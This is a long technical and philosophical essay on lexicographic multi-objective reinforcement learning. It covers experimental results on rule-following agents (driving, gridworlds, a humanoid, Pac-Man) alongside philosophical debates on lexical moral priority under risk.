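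Clipping Q-values at a threshold, as the 1998 algorithm does, adds a further bias. According to Tercan and Prabhu, *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) showed that this bias is especially harmful with function approximation. It can arise even when the network's errors average to zero. Suppose an action's true value is exactly at a threshold of 0, and the network's estimate is 0.01 too high half the time and 0.01 too low the other half. Clipping removes the high errors and keeps the low ones, so the average error becomes -0.005, and the update passes this underestimate back to earlier states. Two actions that both reach the threshold also stop tying when the network estimates one of them below it.

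Li and Czarnecki's agent uses a tolerance instead of clipping. It learned to yield and change lanes on multilane roads and at intersections, then drove on a ring road without further training or loss of performance. The same tolerance rule fails in the small maze with one bad tile, so success on the road doesn't show that the rule is sound in general.

Vamplew and colleagues describe another error, value function interference, which can occur even when every reward is certain. In their example, utility is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. From one state the agent can reach $(7,-1,-5)$ or $(7,-5,-1)$, each with a utility of 9. If it alternates between them, its estimate for entering that state approaches their average, $(7,-3,-3)$, which has a utility of 5, so the agent prefers a different path with a utility of 7.

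Vamplew and colleagues tested this with agents that store their value estimates in tables, running 100 trials for each combination of learning settings. Breaking ties by a fixed rule instead of at random prevented the mistake in about 1,500 trials, almost 30% of the total. Some mistakes remained, probably because the agent's preferred action also changes while it learns. Earlier research had found that deep Q-learning agents change their preferred action extremely often, so Vamplew and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in neural networks.

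In lexicographic Q-learning, interference would mainly distort the lower objectives. At the delivery robot's junction, the quiet road has a task value of 8 and the crowded square 12. If errors in the rule estimates keep moving the square in and out of the accepted set, the street before the junction gets a task value of around 10, before discounting. A robot that always obeys the rule gets only 8 there, but it would choose this street over one that is truly worth 9. The distorted task values don't affect the rule estimate, because the top objective's update ignores the objectives below it.

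### Objectives that share parameters

Suppose a network sets the robot's speed to $\theta$ times the width of the street. On an empty road 10 metres wide, the best speed for the task is 50 km/h, which requires $\theta = 5$. On a school street 6 metres wide, the rule allows at most 20 km/h, which requires $\theta$ to be at most 3.33. A table could store the two speeds separately, but the network uses the same $\theta$ for both streets, so obeying the rule limits the robot to about 33 km/h on the empty road. Each training step that raises its speed there also raises it on the school street.

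The gradients of the two objectives point in opposite directions here. The projection methods remove the part of the task gradient that works against the rule, but they need recent data from the school street to estimate it. If the latest batch of trips used only wide roads, the rule's estimated gradient is zero and nothing stops the increase.

Qiu and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they compared four methods on a map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order of priority. The table gives the average returns over ten random seeds after a million steps.

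| Method | Stay on the map (best: 100) | Avoid the obstacle (best: 0) | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 100 | -19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic policy gradient | 100 | -20 | 740 |
| Half-space projection without subproblem exploration | 100 | -12 | 704 |
| Half-space projection with subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the last method, their own, avoided the obstacle. The others found the direct way to the goal early in training and kept using it. But under the strict order, the last method ranks below all the others, because it scored 98 rather than 100 on staying on the map, which has the highest priority. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing 2 points to random exploration that had not yet died out. This is plausible, but it means that even judging the experiment requires a tolerance for small differences in score.

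On a second map, the researchers placed two goals symmetrically behind the obstacle and ranked one above the other. Without subproblem exploration, the agent scored 199 on the higher-ranked goal and 604 on the lower-ranked one. When they swapped the ranking, it scored 258 and 612, so it still did better on the lower-ranked goal. They attribute this to the agent's early trips, which covered only a small area, mostly near the lower-ranked goal. This biased the gradient estimates, so directions that the higher objectives should have ruled out appeared to be permitted. With subproblem exploration, which regularly trains the agent on the higher priorities alone, it scored 587 on the higher-ranked goal and 459 on the lower-ranked one, and 591 and 426 after the swap.

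Tercan and Prabhu's experiments show how much the result of training can depend on its random starting point. With cone projection, a two-layer network succeeded in only four of ten runs on a maze where reaching the goal came first, and in seven of ten on another where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second. A run counted as successful if the agent met its objectives in 90% of 100 test episodes, so a successful agent could still fail in one episode out of ten. If each training run has a 40% chance of success, a designer who trains ten networks will almost certainly get at least one that works. Testing will quickly show which one works if failures are common, but if the rule concerns a rare harm, it takes thousands of test episodes per network.

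A third experiment used a tree in which five left-or-right choices lead to one of 32 leaves. Each leaf carries a fruit with six nutrients, and the agent ranks the nutrients and sets a threshold for each except the last. Thresholded Q-learning did not find the right leaf, although a person could find it by comparing the 32 lists of nutrients. Projection onto half-spaces also failed, while cone projection succeeded with a suitable margin. On Qiu and colleagues' map, cone projection went through the obstacle, while projection onto half-spaces with subproblem exploration avoided it. In both papers, the researchers' own method did best, but they chose the tests and the competitors' settings. Qiu and colleagues attribute the earlier methods' poor results to thresholds and multipliers that are hard to set.

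They also tested their method on a simulated humanoid with 17 joint motors, which had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. They compared it with ordinary policy-gradient learning on the environment's standard weighted sum of rewards, averaging the results over five seeds.

| Method | Staying upright | Moving forward | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 571 | 62 | 27 |
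| Half-space projection with subproblem exploration | 543 | 108 | 16 |

The agent gets 5 points for every step it stays up, so the weighted-sum agent lasted about 114 steps and the lexicographic one about 109. The gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. If it is real, the lexicographic agent did slightly worse on its top priority in exchange for a large gain on the second. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to their schedule, which spends only part of training on staying upright. The schedule that restores the priority order on one task may therefore weaken it on another.

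*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses separate networks for safety and speed, which avoids much of the conflict caused by sharing parameters. Rietz and colleagues also freeze the rule's network so that learning the task can't change it. In effect, they add a reward of minus infinity for every forbidden action. They present this as a way of turning a lexicographic problem into a scalar one, but minus infinity is not a real number, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that no real-valued utility can represent a strict order.

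They compared this method with five others on the map with the upside-down U. Two of these train a policy on the obstacle first, and then train it on the task with an extra term that keeps it close to the original policy. Another keeps the frozen rule network but uses it to subtract 100 from the task reward for each forbidden action. Only the method with the hard filter kept collisions at zero while learning the task. The agents that had already learned to avoid the obstacle started hitting it. Some of the other methods reached the goal faster, because they went through the obstacle. The task subtracts 5 points for every step outside the goal area, so a penalty of 100 equals 20 steps, and an agent can score higher by hitting the obstacle if the detour is long enough.

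Before any training on the combined problem, the filtered agent never collided but sometimes got stuck inside the U. After training, it did about as well as a reference planning algorithm, even when it made no new trips and used only data from the earlier task training with the forbidden actions removed. The method also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions. The arm moved around a forbidden block, while an agent that added the two Q-functions moved through it.

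Once the rule network is frozen, later training can't correct its mistakes. The network learned from the places the agent visited while training on the rule alone, so its estimates may be poor if the task later takes the agent elsewhere. The agent also has to collide in this first stage to learn the penalty for collisions, so the stage belongs in a simulator.

### A rule that the agent can't learn

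Skalse and colleagues describe the result in Intersection as "failing gracefully", because their algorithms optimize the second objective if the first is too difficult. This is sensible for two preferences about travel, such as comfort and speed, because an agent that can't make the ride more comfortable can still make it faster. But if the first objective is a ban on hitting other cars, the agent learns to get through the junction more successfully while crashing as often as a random driver.

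The algorithms themselves cause this. In the deep Q-learning version, a network that can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones gives them similar estimates, so they all pass the filter and the agent chooses among them based on the task. In the policy-gradient versions, the limit on collisions is set at the level the agent has already reached. If training never gets the crash rate below that of a random policy, the constraint only requires the agent to crash no more often than that. Nothing then pushes the multiplier up, and most further progress is on the task.

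An agent that behaves like this doesn't violate the lexicographic order. If two policies crash equally often, the one that reaches its destination more often ranks higher. The order only compares policies and doesn't set a minimum standard for them. A moral rule usually does set one, since most people would say that a driver who can't cross a junction without crashing should not try.

A fixed threshold supplies the missing requirement. Under Tercan and Prabhu's method, an agent that hasn't reached the threshold for collisions learns only to avoid collisions, and the task reward doesn't count. This agent might never learn to cross the junction, but its designer would notice, because the method would give it no task reward. The designer could also give it a safe default, such as stopping and calling a human driver, whenever it is below the threshold. But if the network overestimates the agent's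 safety, the agent will seem to have reached the threshold when it hasn't, so somebody has to count actual collisions.

The results for the constrained learners in Intersection don't show whether a limit would have worked better. The learner with a limit on average cost was allowed an average of 1, so it could crash about once per trip and still satisfy its constraint. It was also among the best at reaching the destination. A limit of one collision per thousand trips would have made the comparison more informative.

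It is also unclear why collisions were too hard to avoid. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units, so they weren't especially small. Training an agent on collisions alone, with no reward for arriving, would help settle this. If it also crashed as often as a random driver, the problem would lie in the signal, the network or the amount of training. If it learned to avoid collisions, the task must have interfered.

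### An experiment that could settle the matter

All these experiments use games and simulated vehicles or robots. With language models, another trained model often scores compliance with the rule and adds its own errors. Neither *EvoIdeator*, with its reversed reward formula, nor Nayebi's bound on failure shows whether a trained language model keeps a priority order.

A decisive experiment would need a world small enough for a planner to compute the lexicographically best policy exactly. The agent would see it only through images, so it would need a network. The researchers would train lexicographic agents, a weighted-sum agent and an agent trained only on the rule, and count each agent's violations over whole runs. Comparison with the planner's policy would show how many violations are avoidable, and comparison with the rule-only agent would show how many a network of that kind can learn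 to avoid.

They would then repeat the training with larger and larger task rewards. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, did something similar in four small gridworlds. In one of them, an agent has to deliver bottles without leaving any on the floor. The paper multiplied the task reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, did the same with the reward for avoiding side effects, and compared a thresholded lexicographic learner with several smooth functions. An agent using one of the smooth functions learned faster than the thresholded lexicographic learner.

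That function turns a loss of $x$ into $1 - e^{x}$ and a gain of $x$ into $\ln(1+x)$, and adds the results. A loss of 1 becomes about -1.7, which a gain of about 4.6 offsets. A loss of 5 becomes about -147, and offsetting it would take a gain of roughly $10^{64}$. The same violation can therefore be easy to offset or practically forbidden, depending on the unit in which the designer measures it. Learning speed does not measure this effect, so the number of violations is the useful measure as the rewards change.

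If a network keeps a strict order, its violations should stay at the level of the rule-only agent as the task reward grows. This would be a hard test for the lexicographic policy gradient. If the rule starts with 10 times the weight of the task, multiplying the task reward by 100 leaves the rule with a tenth of the task's weight, and the multiplier has to make up the difference before the agent settles into breaking the rule. For deep Q-learning with separate networks, rescaling the task reward shouldn't affect which actions pass the filter, so a rise in violations would point to errors in the rule network, perhaps because the agent now visits unfamiliar states.

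Varying the networks would help to identify what causes the violations. If they come from limited capacity, they should fall as the networks get wider, as the theorem for two-layer networks predicts. If they come from shared parameters, separate or frozen networks should remove them at the same width. If the rule-only agent does no better than a random one, the rule is too hard for that training setup, and the experiment can't test the order.

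Finally, the researchers would add options like the canal path, with progressively smaller risks and higher task rewards, and leave the tolerances unchanged. A network that avoids a risk of 0.01 may not distinguish a risk of 0.0001 from zero, and it would then take that risk for any reward.

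## Moral priority under risk

An agent that learned a lexicographic order perfectly would minimize its expected violations before it considered anything else. Philosophers, who call a strict priority a lexical priority, disagree about whether a moral priority requires this. In their standard example, which involves no risk, someone must either kill an innocent person or give each of many others a mild headache. Many people think no number of headaches could justify the killing, but that judgment doesn't settle what to do when preventing the headaches brings only a one-in-a-million chance of a death.

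Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that risk is a serious problem for absolutist theories, on which no benefit can justify certain acts. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every theory on which some reason outweighs any quantity of a lesser good. These include theories about duties and theories about value, such as the view that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of minor pleasure.

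Huemer considers three ways an absolutist could treat an act that has a probability $p$ of breaking an absolute rule. If the absolutist forbids the act whenever $p$ is above zero, the rule forbids nearly everything, because almost any act might, for instance, break a promise that the agent has forgotten. If the absolutist forbids the act only when $p$ is exactly 1, the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third way is to set a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and hold that no benefit can justify the act when $p$ is above $t$. Huemer argues that a threshold leads to verdicts on single acts that contradict the verdicts on combinations of those acts.

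### Tiny risks, tied options and conflicting verdicts

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical priority against three problems that this critique raises.

Risk is a problem for strict priority because even a tiny chance of a violation is enough to forbid an act. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) gives the example of a friend with a headache, where driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. If avoiding deaths has strict priority over relieving headaches, the driver must stay at home, even if the trip would relieve a billion headaches.

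The problem of permissiveness arises when every option carries some risk and the theory gives a violation an infinitely negative value. In another of Smith's examples, a doctor has to treat a fatal disease with one of three medicines, whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, and the theory permits the doctor to choose the most dangerous one.

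The problem of agglomeration is that verdicts on single choices can conflict with the verdict on all of them together. Jackson and Smith imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident, and the marksman doesn't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

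Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each skier has an independent 0.06 chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1 - 0.94^2$, or about 0.116. Judging the shots separately would permit both, but killing both skiers with a single bullet would still exceed the threshold, and the number of bullets seems morally irrelevant.

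Huemer gives a parallel example for duties to bring something about. A donor has $20,000 and thinks that producing an artistic masterpiece has priority over helping any number of poor people. Two artists need $10,000 each. If the threshold is a 0.1 chance of success and each artist has a 0.08 chance of producing a masterpiece, neither gift is worth making on its own, since the money would do more good for the poor. Together the gifts have a 0.15 chance of success, so the donor must make both.

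### Replacing infinite losses with vectors

In reply, Lee-Stronach first gives each outcome a vector utility instead of an infinite one. A death has utility $(-1, 0)$ and a headache has utility $(0, -1)$. An act's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' vectors, weighted by probability. Lee-Stronach then ranks acts lexicographically by expected utility, as in Hausner's theory.

This removes the permissiveness problem. The three medicines now have expected utilities of $(-0.2, 0)$, $(-0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.00000001, 0)$, so the doctor must choose the safest. The vectors also distinguish two deaths from one, which a single infinite loss can't do.

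The agglomeration problem also disappears if the agent ranks whole combinations of acts. Suppose doing $A$ is better than omitting it whether or not the agent does $B$, and likewise for $B$. Then doing both is better than doing either alone, and doing either alone is better than doing neither, so doing both ranks first. Any consistent ranking of the combinations therefore satisfies the principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". In the skiers case, each shot has a 0.06 chance of breaking the rule and not shooting has none, so the best option under the strict order is to take neither shot. The verdicts on the individual shots and on the pair agree, but the avalanches kill twenty people.

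The problem of risk remains because the drive to the pharmacy has an expected utility of $(-0.00000001, 0)$, which ranks below $(0, -1)$ for one headache and below $(0, -1{,}000{,}000{,}000)$ for a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the same combination of a violation signal and a lexicographic order "implausibly fanatical" because the agent must minimize the probability of violations no matter what else it gives up.

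A learning agent has the same problem, because its options nearly always differ slightly in risk, so the top objective alone determines its choice. This may be why the safest agent in GridNav earned no reward. An agent given this order will stay at home rather than make the pharmacy drive, so the philosophical counterexample is also a practical problem for designers.

### Ignoring small risks

The second part of Lee-Stronach's reply is to leave sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the calculation. If the cutoff is 0.00000002, the driver may ignore the chance of a fatal accident. The drive then has a utility of $(0, 0)$, which is better than one headache. This solves the problem of risk, but it brings back the agglomeration problem. A plan to make three such drives has a risk of about 0.00000003, which is above the cutoff, so the theory permits each drive but forbids the plan. The remedy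 used in learning algorithms, a tolerance applied to each decision, has a similar flaw.

Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that if enough people take small risks for trivial benefits over a long enough time, somebody will eventually die for those benefits. Lazar asks whether an absolutist who accepts this has abandoned absolutism in the long run.

Smith raises a different objection, that the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose a person picks a painkiller at random from a pile of 100 million pills, ten of which are poisonous, and the cutoff is again 0.00000002. If "picks a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is 0.0000001, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 0.00000001, and the agent may ignore all ten. Merging equally bad outcomes solves this case, but not one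 in which the first poisonous pill would kill one person, the second would kill two, and so on up to ten. Those outcomes aren't equally bad, so the agent would have to count them separately and could ignore them all, which would make picking a pill permissible because more lives were at stake.

If every pill, including each harmless one, counts as its own outcome, then every outcome is improbable enough to ignore and there is nothing left to calculate. Lee-Stronach avoids this by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. When every pill is a separate outcome, all the outcomes are equally likely, so the agent can't ignore any of them and is not permitted to pick a pill. But if the harmless pills count as a single outcome, the probability of picking any particular poisonous pill is tiny by comparison, and the agent may ignore it. The verdict therefore still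 depends on how the outcomes are described.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that its occurrence would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, such as a brake failure, but picking a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains some wouldn't, however large the pile. Dividing an outcome into finer ones doesn't make it more abnormal, so the agent can't get round the rule by redescribing its options. But the agent may then ignore the one-in-100-million risk of the drive but not the risk from one poisonous pill in a pile of 100 billion, although the drive is a thousand times more dangerous. The rule would also be hard to train into an agent that learns from how often things happen.

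Another way to avoid ignoring real risks is to choose rules that the agent can be certain of not breaking. The doctrine of double effect, for example, distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. A pilot can't be certain that a raid on a military target will spare civilians but may be certain of not intending to kill any. Huemer objects that people can harm someone intentionally without knowing whether that person is innocent, so the question of how much risk to accept still arises. The approach works better for a software agent whose rule concerns only its own commands, because the agent can be sure that it hasn't sent a command to delete a protected file.

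### Limits on totals and limits for each person

A defender of thresholds could apply them to a whole series of acts, as a constrained MDP does. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, using Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong knowingly to punish an innocent person. Suppose the limit is a 0.01 chance of punishing anyone innocent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. A country with a million such convictions should expect to punish ten innocent people, so the limit forbids its entire justice system. Giving each juror a separate limit has odd results too. With a limit of 5%, a jury that had already convicted one defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

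Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the limit should protect each person separately. Courts could then punish some innocent people over the years, as long as no single defendant faced too high a risk. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier called Joe who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. In his example, the limit on the risk to any one person is 10%.

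| Tactic | Risk to each person | Expected innocent deaths | Chance of killing any innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building where all 500 people may be civilians | 10% | 50 | 10% |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The individual limit rules out only the first tactic, which is clearly the least bad. A lexicographic order that counts expected victims ranks the three tactics sensibly. But a signal that gives -1 once however many people die, like Shakerinava and colleagues' safety component, ranks bombing the building above shooting the brother, because bombing has a 10% chance of killing at least one person and shooting has a 10.1% chance.

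### Bounded benefits and finite weights

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism with ordinary expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each additional life saved adds less utility than the one before, and the total for saving any number of lives stays below, say, 100, while killing an innocent person has a utility of -1000. No number of lives saved can then justify killing someone for certain. A 10% chance of killing has an expected utility of -100, so no number of lives saved can justify a risk that high, but saving enough lives can justify a smaller risk.

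This gives a threshold without making it a separate rule, although choosing -1000 over -2000 is no less arbitrary than choosing 10% over 5%. A weighted sum with a capped task reward and a large penalty works the same way.

Smith objects that the method gives some people's wellbeing less weight than others'. In his illustration, the first headache has a badness of 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death with a badness of 2 is worse than any number of headaches. But the second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's, and the thirtieth person's counts for almost nothing.

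The numbers are also hard to reconcile with ordinary judgments about risk. If the penalty for a death is 2, a person could take nearly a 50% chance of killing someone to relieve one headache. If the penalty is 100 million, relieving one headache just balances the risk of the pharmacy drive, but relieving every headache in the world would justify only twice that risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proves more generally that, given modest further assumptions, the view that an important good can outrank any amount of a trivial one is incompatible with separability. Separability is the principle that a comparison of outcomes may ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect.

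Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with a finite weight $W$, a violation that occurs with probability $p$ counts with weight $pW$. This is a weighted sum, and Huemer thinks it leaves room for rights that only extreme circumstances can outweigh. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney replies that finite weights give up most of what is distinctive about deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.

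Tarsney instead derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose also that keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad, and that if no promise was made, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Painting then dominates the game exactly when the probability of having made the promise is at least 0.5. Below that, neither option dominates.

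The result depends on counting a kept promise as infinitely good. A violation signal gives 0 both for keeping a promise and for never having made one. With that signal, the game always has some chance of yielding $(0, 20)$, which painting can't match, so painting never dominates unless the promise is certain. The threshold of one half is also very high for some rules. It may suit a half-remembered promise, but a 49% chance of killing an innocent person would fall below it.

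### Breaking a rule once to avoid breaking it twice

Suppose a robot has promised one delivery today and two tomorrow. If it makes today's delivery, its battery will run flat and it will miss both of tomorrow's. Its violation signal is -1 for each broken promise. Keeping today's promise returns -2 on the rule and breaking it returns -1, so a learner that minimizes violations breaks today's promise.

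Many deontologists would reject this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a moral constraint as a reason against doing something that doesn't come with an equally strong reason to prevent other acts of the same kind. Under a constraint against lying, for example, nobody should tell one lie to prevent several. Tarsney uses this as the test of a deontological theory. If the theory includes a constraint against breaking promises, it does not recommend breaking one to prevent several later breaches. This looks perverse to a consequentialist, because anyone who thinks broken promises are bad should want fewer of them. The deontologist can answer that the robot owes today's customer a delivery, and that overcommitting itself for tomorrow doesn't weaken this customer's claim.

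The conflict arises only when the agent can't avoid all later violations. If it could keep every promise by planning well, its lowest possible total of violations would be zero, and breaking a promise today could not improve on that. But chance, limited resources and earlier mistakes often rule out such a plan, so an agent whose every option carries some risk will often face this conflict.

Discounting can change the robot's decision, though for the wrong reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, two broken promises 69 steps ahead count for slightly less than one broken now, so the robot keeps today's promise. At 68 steps ahead they count for slightly more, so the robot breaks today's promise to prevent them.

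To express a moral constraint, the reward signal must depend only on what the agent itself does. A robot penalized whenever any vehicle hits a pedestrian would have a reason to hit one person to stop another driver from hitting two. Philosophers can build this restriction into a ranking of outcomes by placing those in which the agent has killed someone below those in which it has let others die.

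The signal must also concern the act the agent is choosing now. The simplest way to do this is to set the rule's discount factor to zero, which is possible in the algorithm by Skalse and colleagues because each objective has its own discount factor. The rule's Q-value is then the expected violation at the current step. The robot keeps today's promise because breaking it scores -1 and keeping it scores 0.

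But the agent no longer looks ahead. Suppose a main road is free of risk and worth 8, while a side street is worth 12 but leads to a square where every exit has a 0.2 chance of a collision. Turning into the side street breaks no rule, so the two options tie under the rule and the agent takes the side street for its higher value. By the time the rule affects its choice, it has no safe option left. The agent also learns nothing from delayed harm. If it drops a crate on a cycle path and a cyclist crashes into the crate an hour later, the penalty applies to whatever the agent is doing then. The signal would have to penalize dropping the crate, so somebody must have foreseen the danger and written a rule about it.

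A designer could keep some foresight by using the violation signal twice, ranking present violations first, all violations from now on second, and the task third. The robot would keep today's promise because of the first component. At the junction, the roads tie on the first component, so the robot takes the main road because of the second. Lexicographic Q-learning would estimate the second component correctly, because its update uses only the later actions allowed by the first component. The agent would therefore not plan on breaking a promise tomorrow that it will actually keep.

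However, the arrangement depends on exact ties in present risk. If the main road has a one-in-a-million chance of an immediate collision and the side street has none, the robot turns into the side street and accepts the 0.2 chance at the square. A tolerance on present violations would prevent this, but the robot could then commit a small present violation to avoid larger ones later, which the present-only signal was meant to rule out.

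## Rules with exceptions and conflicts

A lexicographic order ranks a fixed list of objectives, but some everyday rules have exceptions, some apply only after someone breaks another rule, and some change rank from one situation to the next.

### Exceptions, breaches and changing ranks

Suppose cars may not stop on the road. A taxi may stop briefly to pick up a passenger, but not if there is a parking space nearby. The taxi's permission defeats the ban, and the parking space defeats the permission, so the ban applies again. These exceptions don't change the strict priority order. The violation signal is 0 while the taxi's exception holds and -1 for any other stop on the road, and the agent still puts avoiding violations first.

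It is harder to decide whether a rule that loses a conflict has still been violated. A car may have to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. On one view that Alcaraz describes, the driver has committed a violation, while the logicians Sergot and Prakken treat such cases as exceptions. If crossing the line counts as a violation, an agent will learn to make a long detour to avoid the street with the obstacle, but if it counts as an exception, the agent has no reason to avoid that street and may even prefer it.

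Other rules say what to do after a breach. Guests should arrive on time, and if they are going to be late, they should phone. Philosophers call the duty to phone a contrary-to-duty obligation. Their best-known example is James Forrester's paradox of 1984, in which people should not murder, but if they do, they should murder gently. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguishes two readings. On the compensatory reading, phoning makes up for being late. On the sub-ideal reading, it only makes things less bad. The signal an agent receives depends on the reading, and a single fixed penalty for any breach fits neither:

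| Behaviour | Fixed penalty | Compensatory | Sub-ideal (one point per breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, with a call | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Late, without a call | -1 | -1 | -2 |

Under the fixed penalty, a late agent has no reason to phone. Under the compensatory signal, it will be late whenever that helps with its task, as long as it phones. Counting breaches gives the order most people would expect, but the count depends on how the rule book is worded. If a book bans both "being late" and "keeping people waiting", one late arrival counts twice.

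Some rules change rank with the situation. A family might put bedtime before finishing a film on school nights, and the film before bedtime at weekends. Similarly, Wray and colleagues' car ranks its objectives differently when the driver is tired. A designer can often replace a changing rank with a fixed one by splitting an objective. Here, the order "school-night bedtime, film, weekend bedtime" gives the right answer on any single night. But it also sets priorities between nights, so an agent that plans the whole week would give up every weekend film to remove a tiny risk of one late school night, a priority the family never specified. The list also grows quickly, since five rules in ten situations can require fifty components.

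### From a rule book to a signal

Neufeld's theorem prover handles exceptions before the agent learns anything. Schiehl describes it as using defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations that allows for exceptions. It has strict rules, whose conclusions always hold; defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless there is evidence against them; and defeaters, which only block a conclusion. The taxi's permission to stop would be a defeater. The rule book also contains "counts as" rules, which connect facts to the terms of a rule, so that driving more than 10 km/h over the limit, for example, may count as speeding.

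A violation occurs when the prover derives an obligation and the facts contradict it. Neufeld's original signal was the fixed penalty from the table above, which can't express sub-ideal duties. In a 2023 dissertation, Neufeld added a count of current violations as a further objective, below the fixed penalty and above the task. Schiehl uses the count itself as the signal:

$$R_N(s,a) = -\,|\text{viol}(s,a)|$$

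Here $\text{viol}(s,a)$ is the set of violations that the prover finds for action $a$ in state $s$. Schiehl uses this signal as the first objective in the lexicographic Q-learning of Skalse and colleagues, which filters actions with a tolerance, and uses the game score as the second. Neufeld's earlier strict version failed with approximate values because every move carried some risk of a violation, so the agent stood still.

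The more common way to give a learning agent safety rules is a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes permitted sequences of states. Schiehl writes that Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni showed in 2022 that such formulas can't fully capture norms. They can't distinguish a forbidden action from a permitted one if both lead to the same next state, and they don't specify what the agent should do once full compliance is impossible.

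Neufeld and colleagues also used the prover to filter actions at runtime, so that the agent can choose only among those with the fewest violations. Alcaraz objects that an action may be legal now but lead to an unavoidable violation later. A signal that covers only present violations has the same problem.

### Ghosts that nobody may eat

Schiehl tested the method on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The rule book requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent.

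The first test used a small maze with one ghost, where the highest score without eating the ghost is 599. Schiehl trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games and tested each copy on 1,000 more. A second comparison, after 9,000 training games, includes Neufeld's results. In the results table, the labels "table" and "network" show how an agent stores its values, and "filter" means that the prover removed the worst actions during play.

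| Agent | Training games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, table | 19,000 | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
| Score only, network | 19,000 | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| Lexicographic, table | 19,000 | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| Lexicographic, network | 19,000 | 95.0% | 545 | 1 |
| Score only, with filter (Neufeld) | 9,000 | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided (Neufeld) | 9,000 | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
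| Norm-guided, with filter (Neufeld) | 9,000 | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Lexicographic, table | 9,000 | 82.9% | 441 | 118 |
| Lexicographic, network | 9,000 | 98.7% | 584 | 0 |

The filter kept the score-only agent from eating ghosts, but the agent won fewer than half of its games because it had learned to play with eating ghosts allowed. Neufeld's filtered agent ate one ghost because of a gap in the rule book's translation. Pac-Man reached a power pellet and a ghost in the same step, and the prover didn't recognize this as a violation.

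The lexicographic table learner won more games than the one that optimized only its score. Schiehl's explanation is that avoiding ghosts makes losing less likely. However, the lexicographic agent also had a higher discount factor (0.99 versus 0.8), so it gave more weight to future rewards, and this may account for part of the gain.

The network's near-perfect record is also puzzling. According to the thesis's appendix, its tolerance on the rule rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. If the network's value estimates were accurate, a tolerance of 1 would permit eating one ghost. Either errors in the estimates happened to prevent this, or the appendix reverses the two numbers. A falling tolerance would fit the training record better, since violations peaked after about 2,000 games and then dropped sharply.

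In a larger maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, the method failed. After 9,000 training games, the lexicographic network won 3% of its test games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by the score-only network, which had no rule. The lexicographic network's violations rose during training. The score-only network won only 17% of its games, so the maze was too hard for this network and amount of training even without the rule. With 54,000 training games, a score-only network won 68%. Schiehl did not have the computing resources to try many other settings. Training and testing the lexicographic network once in this maze took about a day, partly because it calls the theorem prover after every move.

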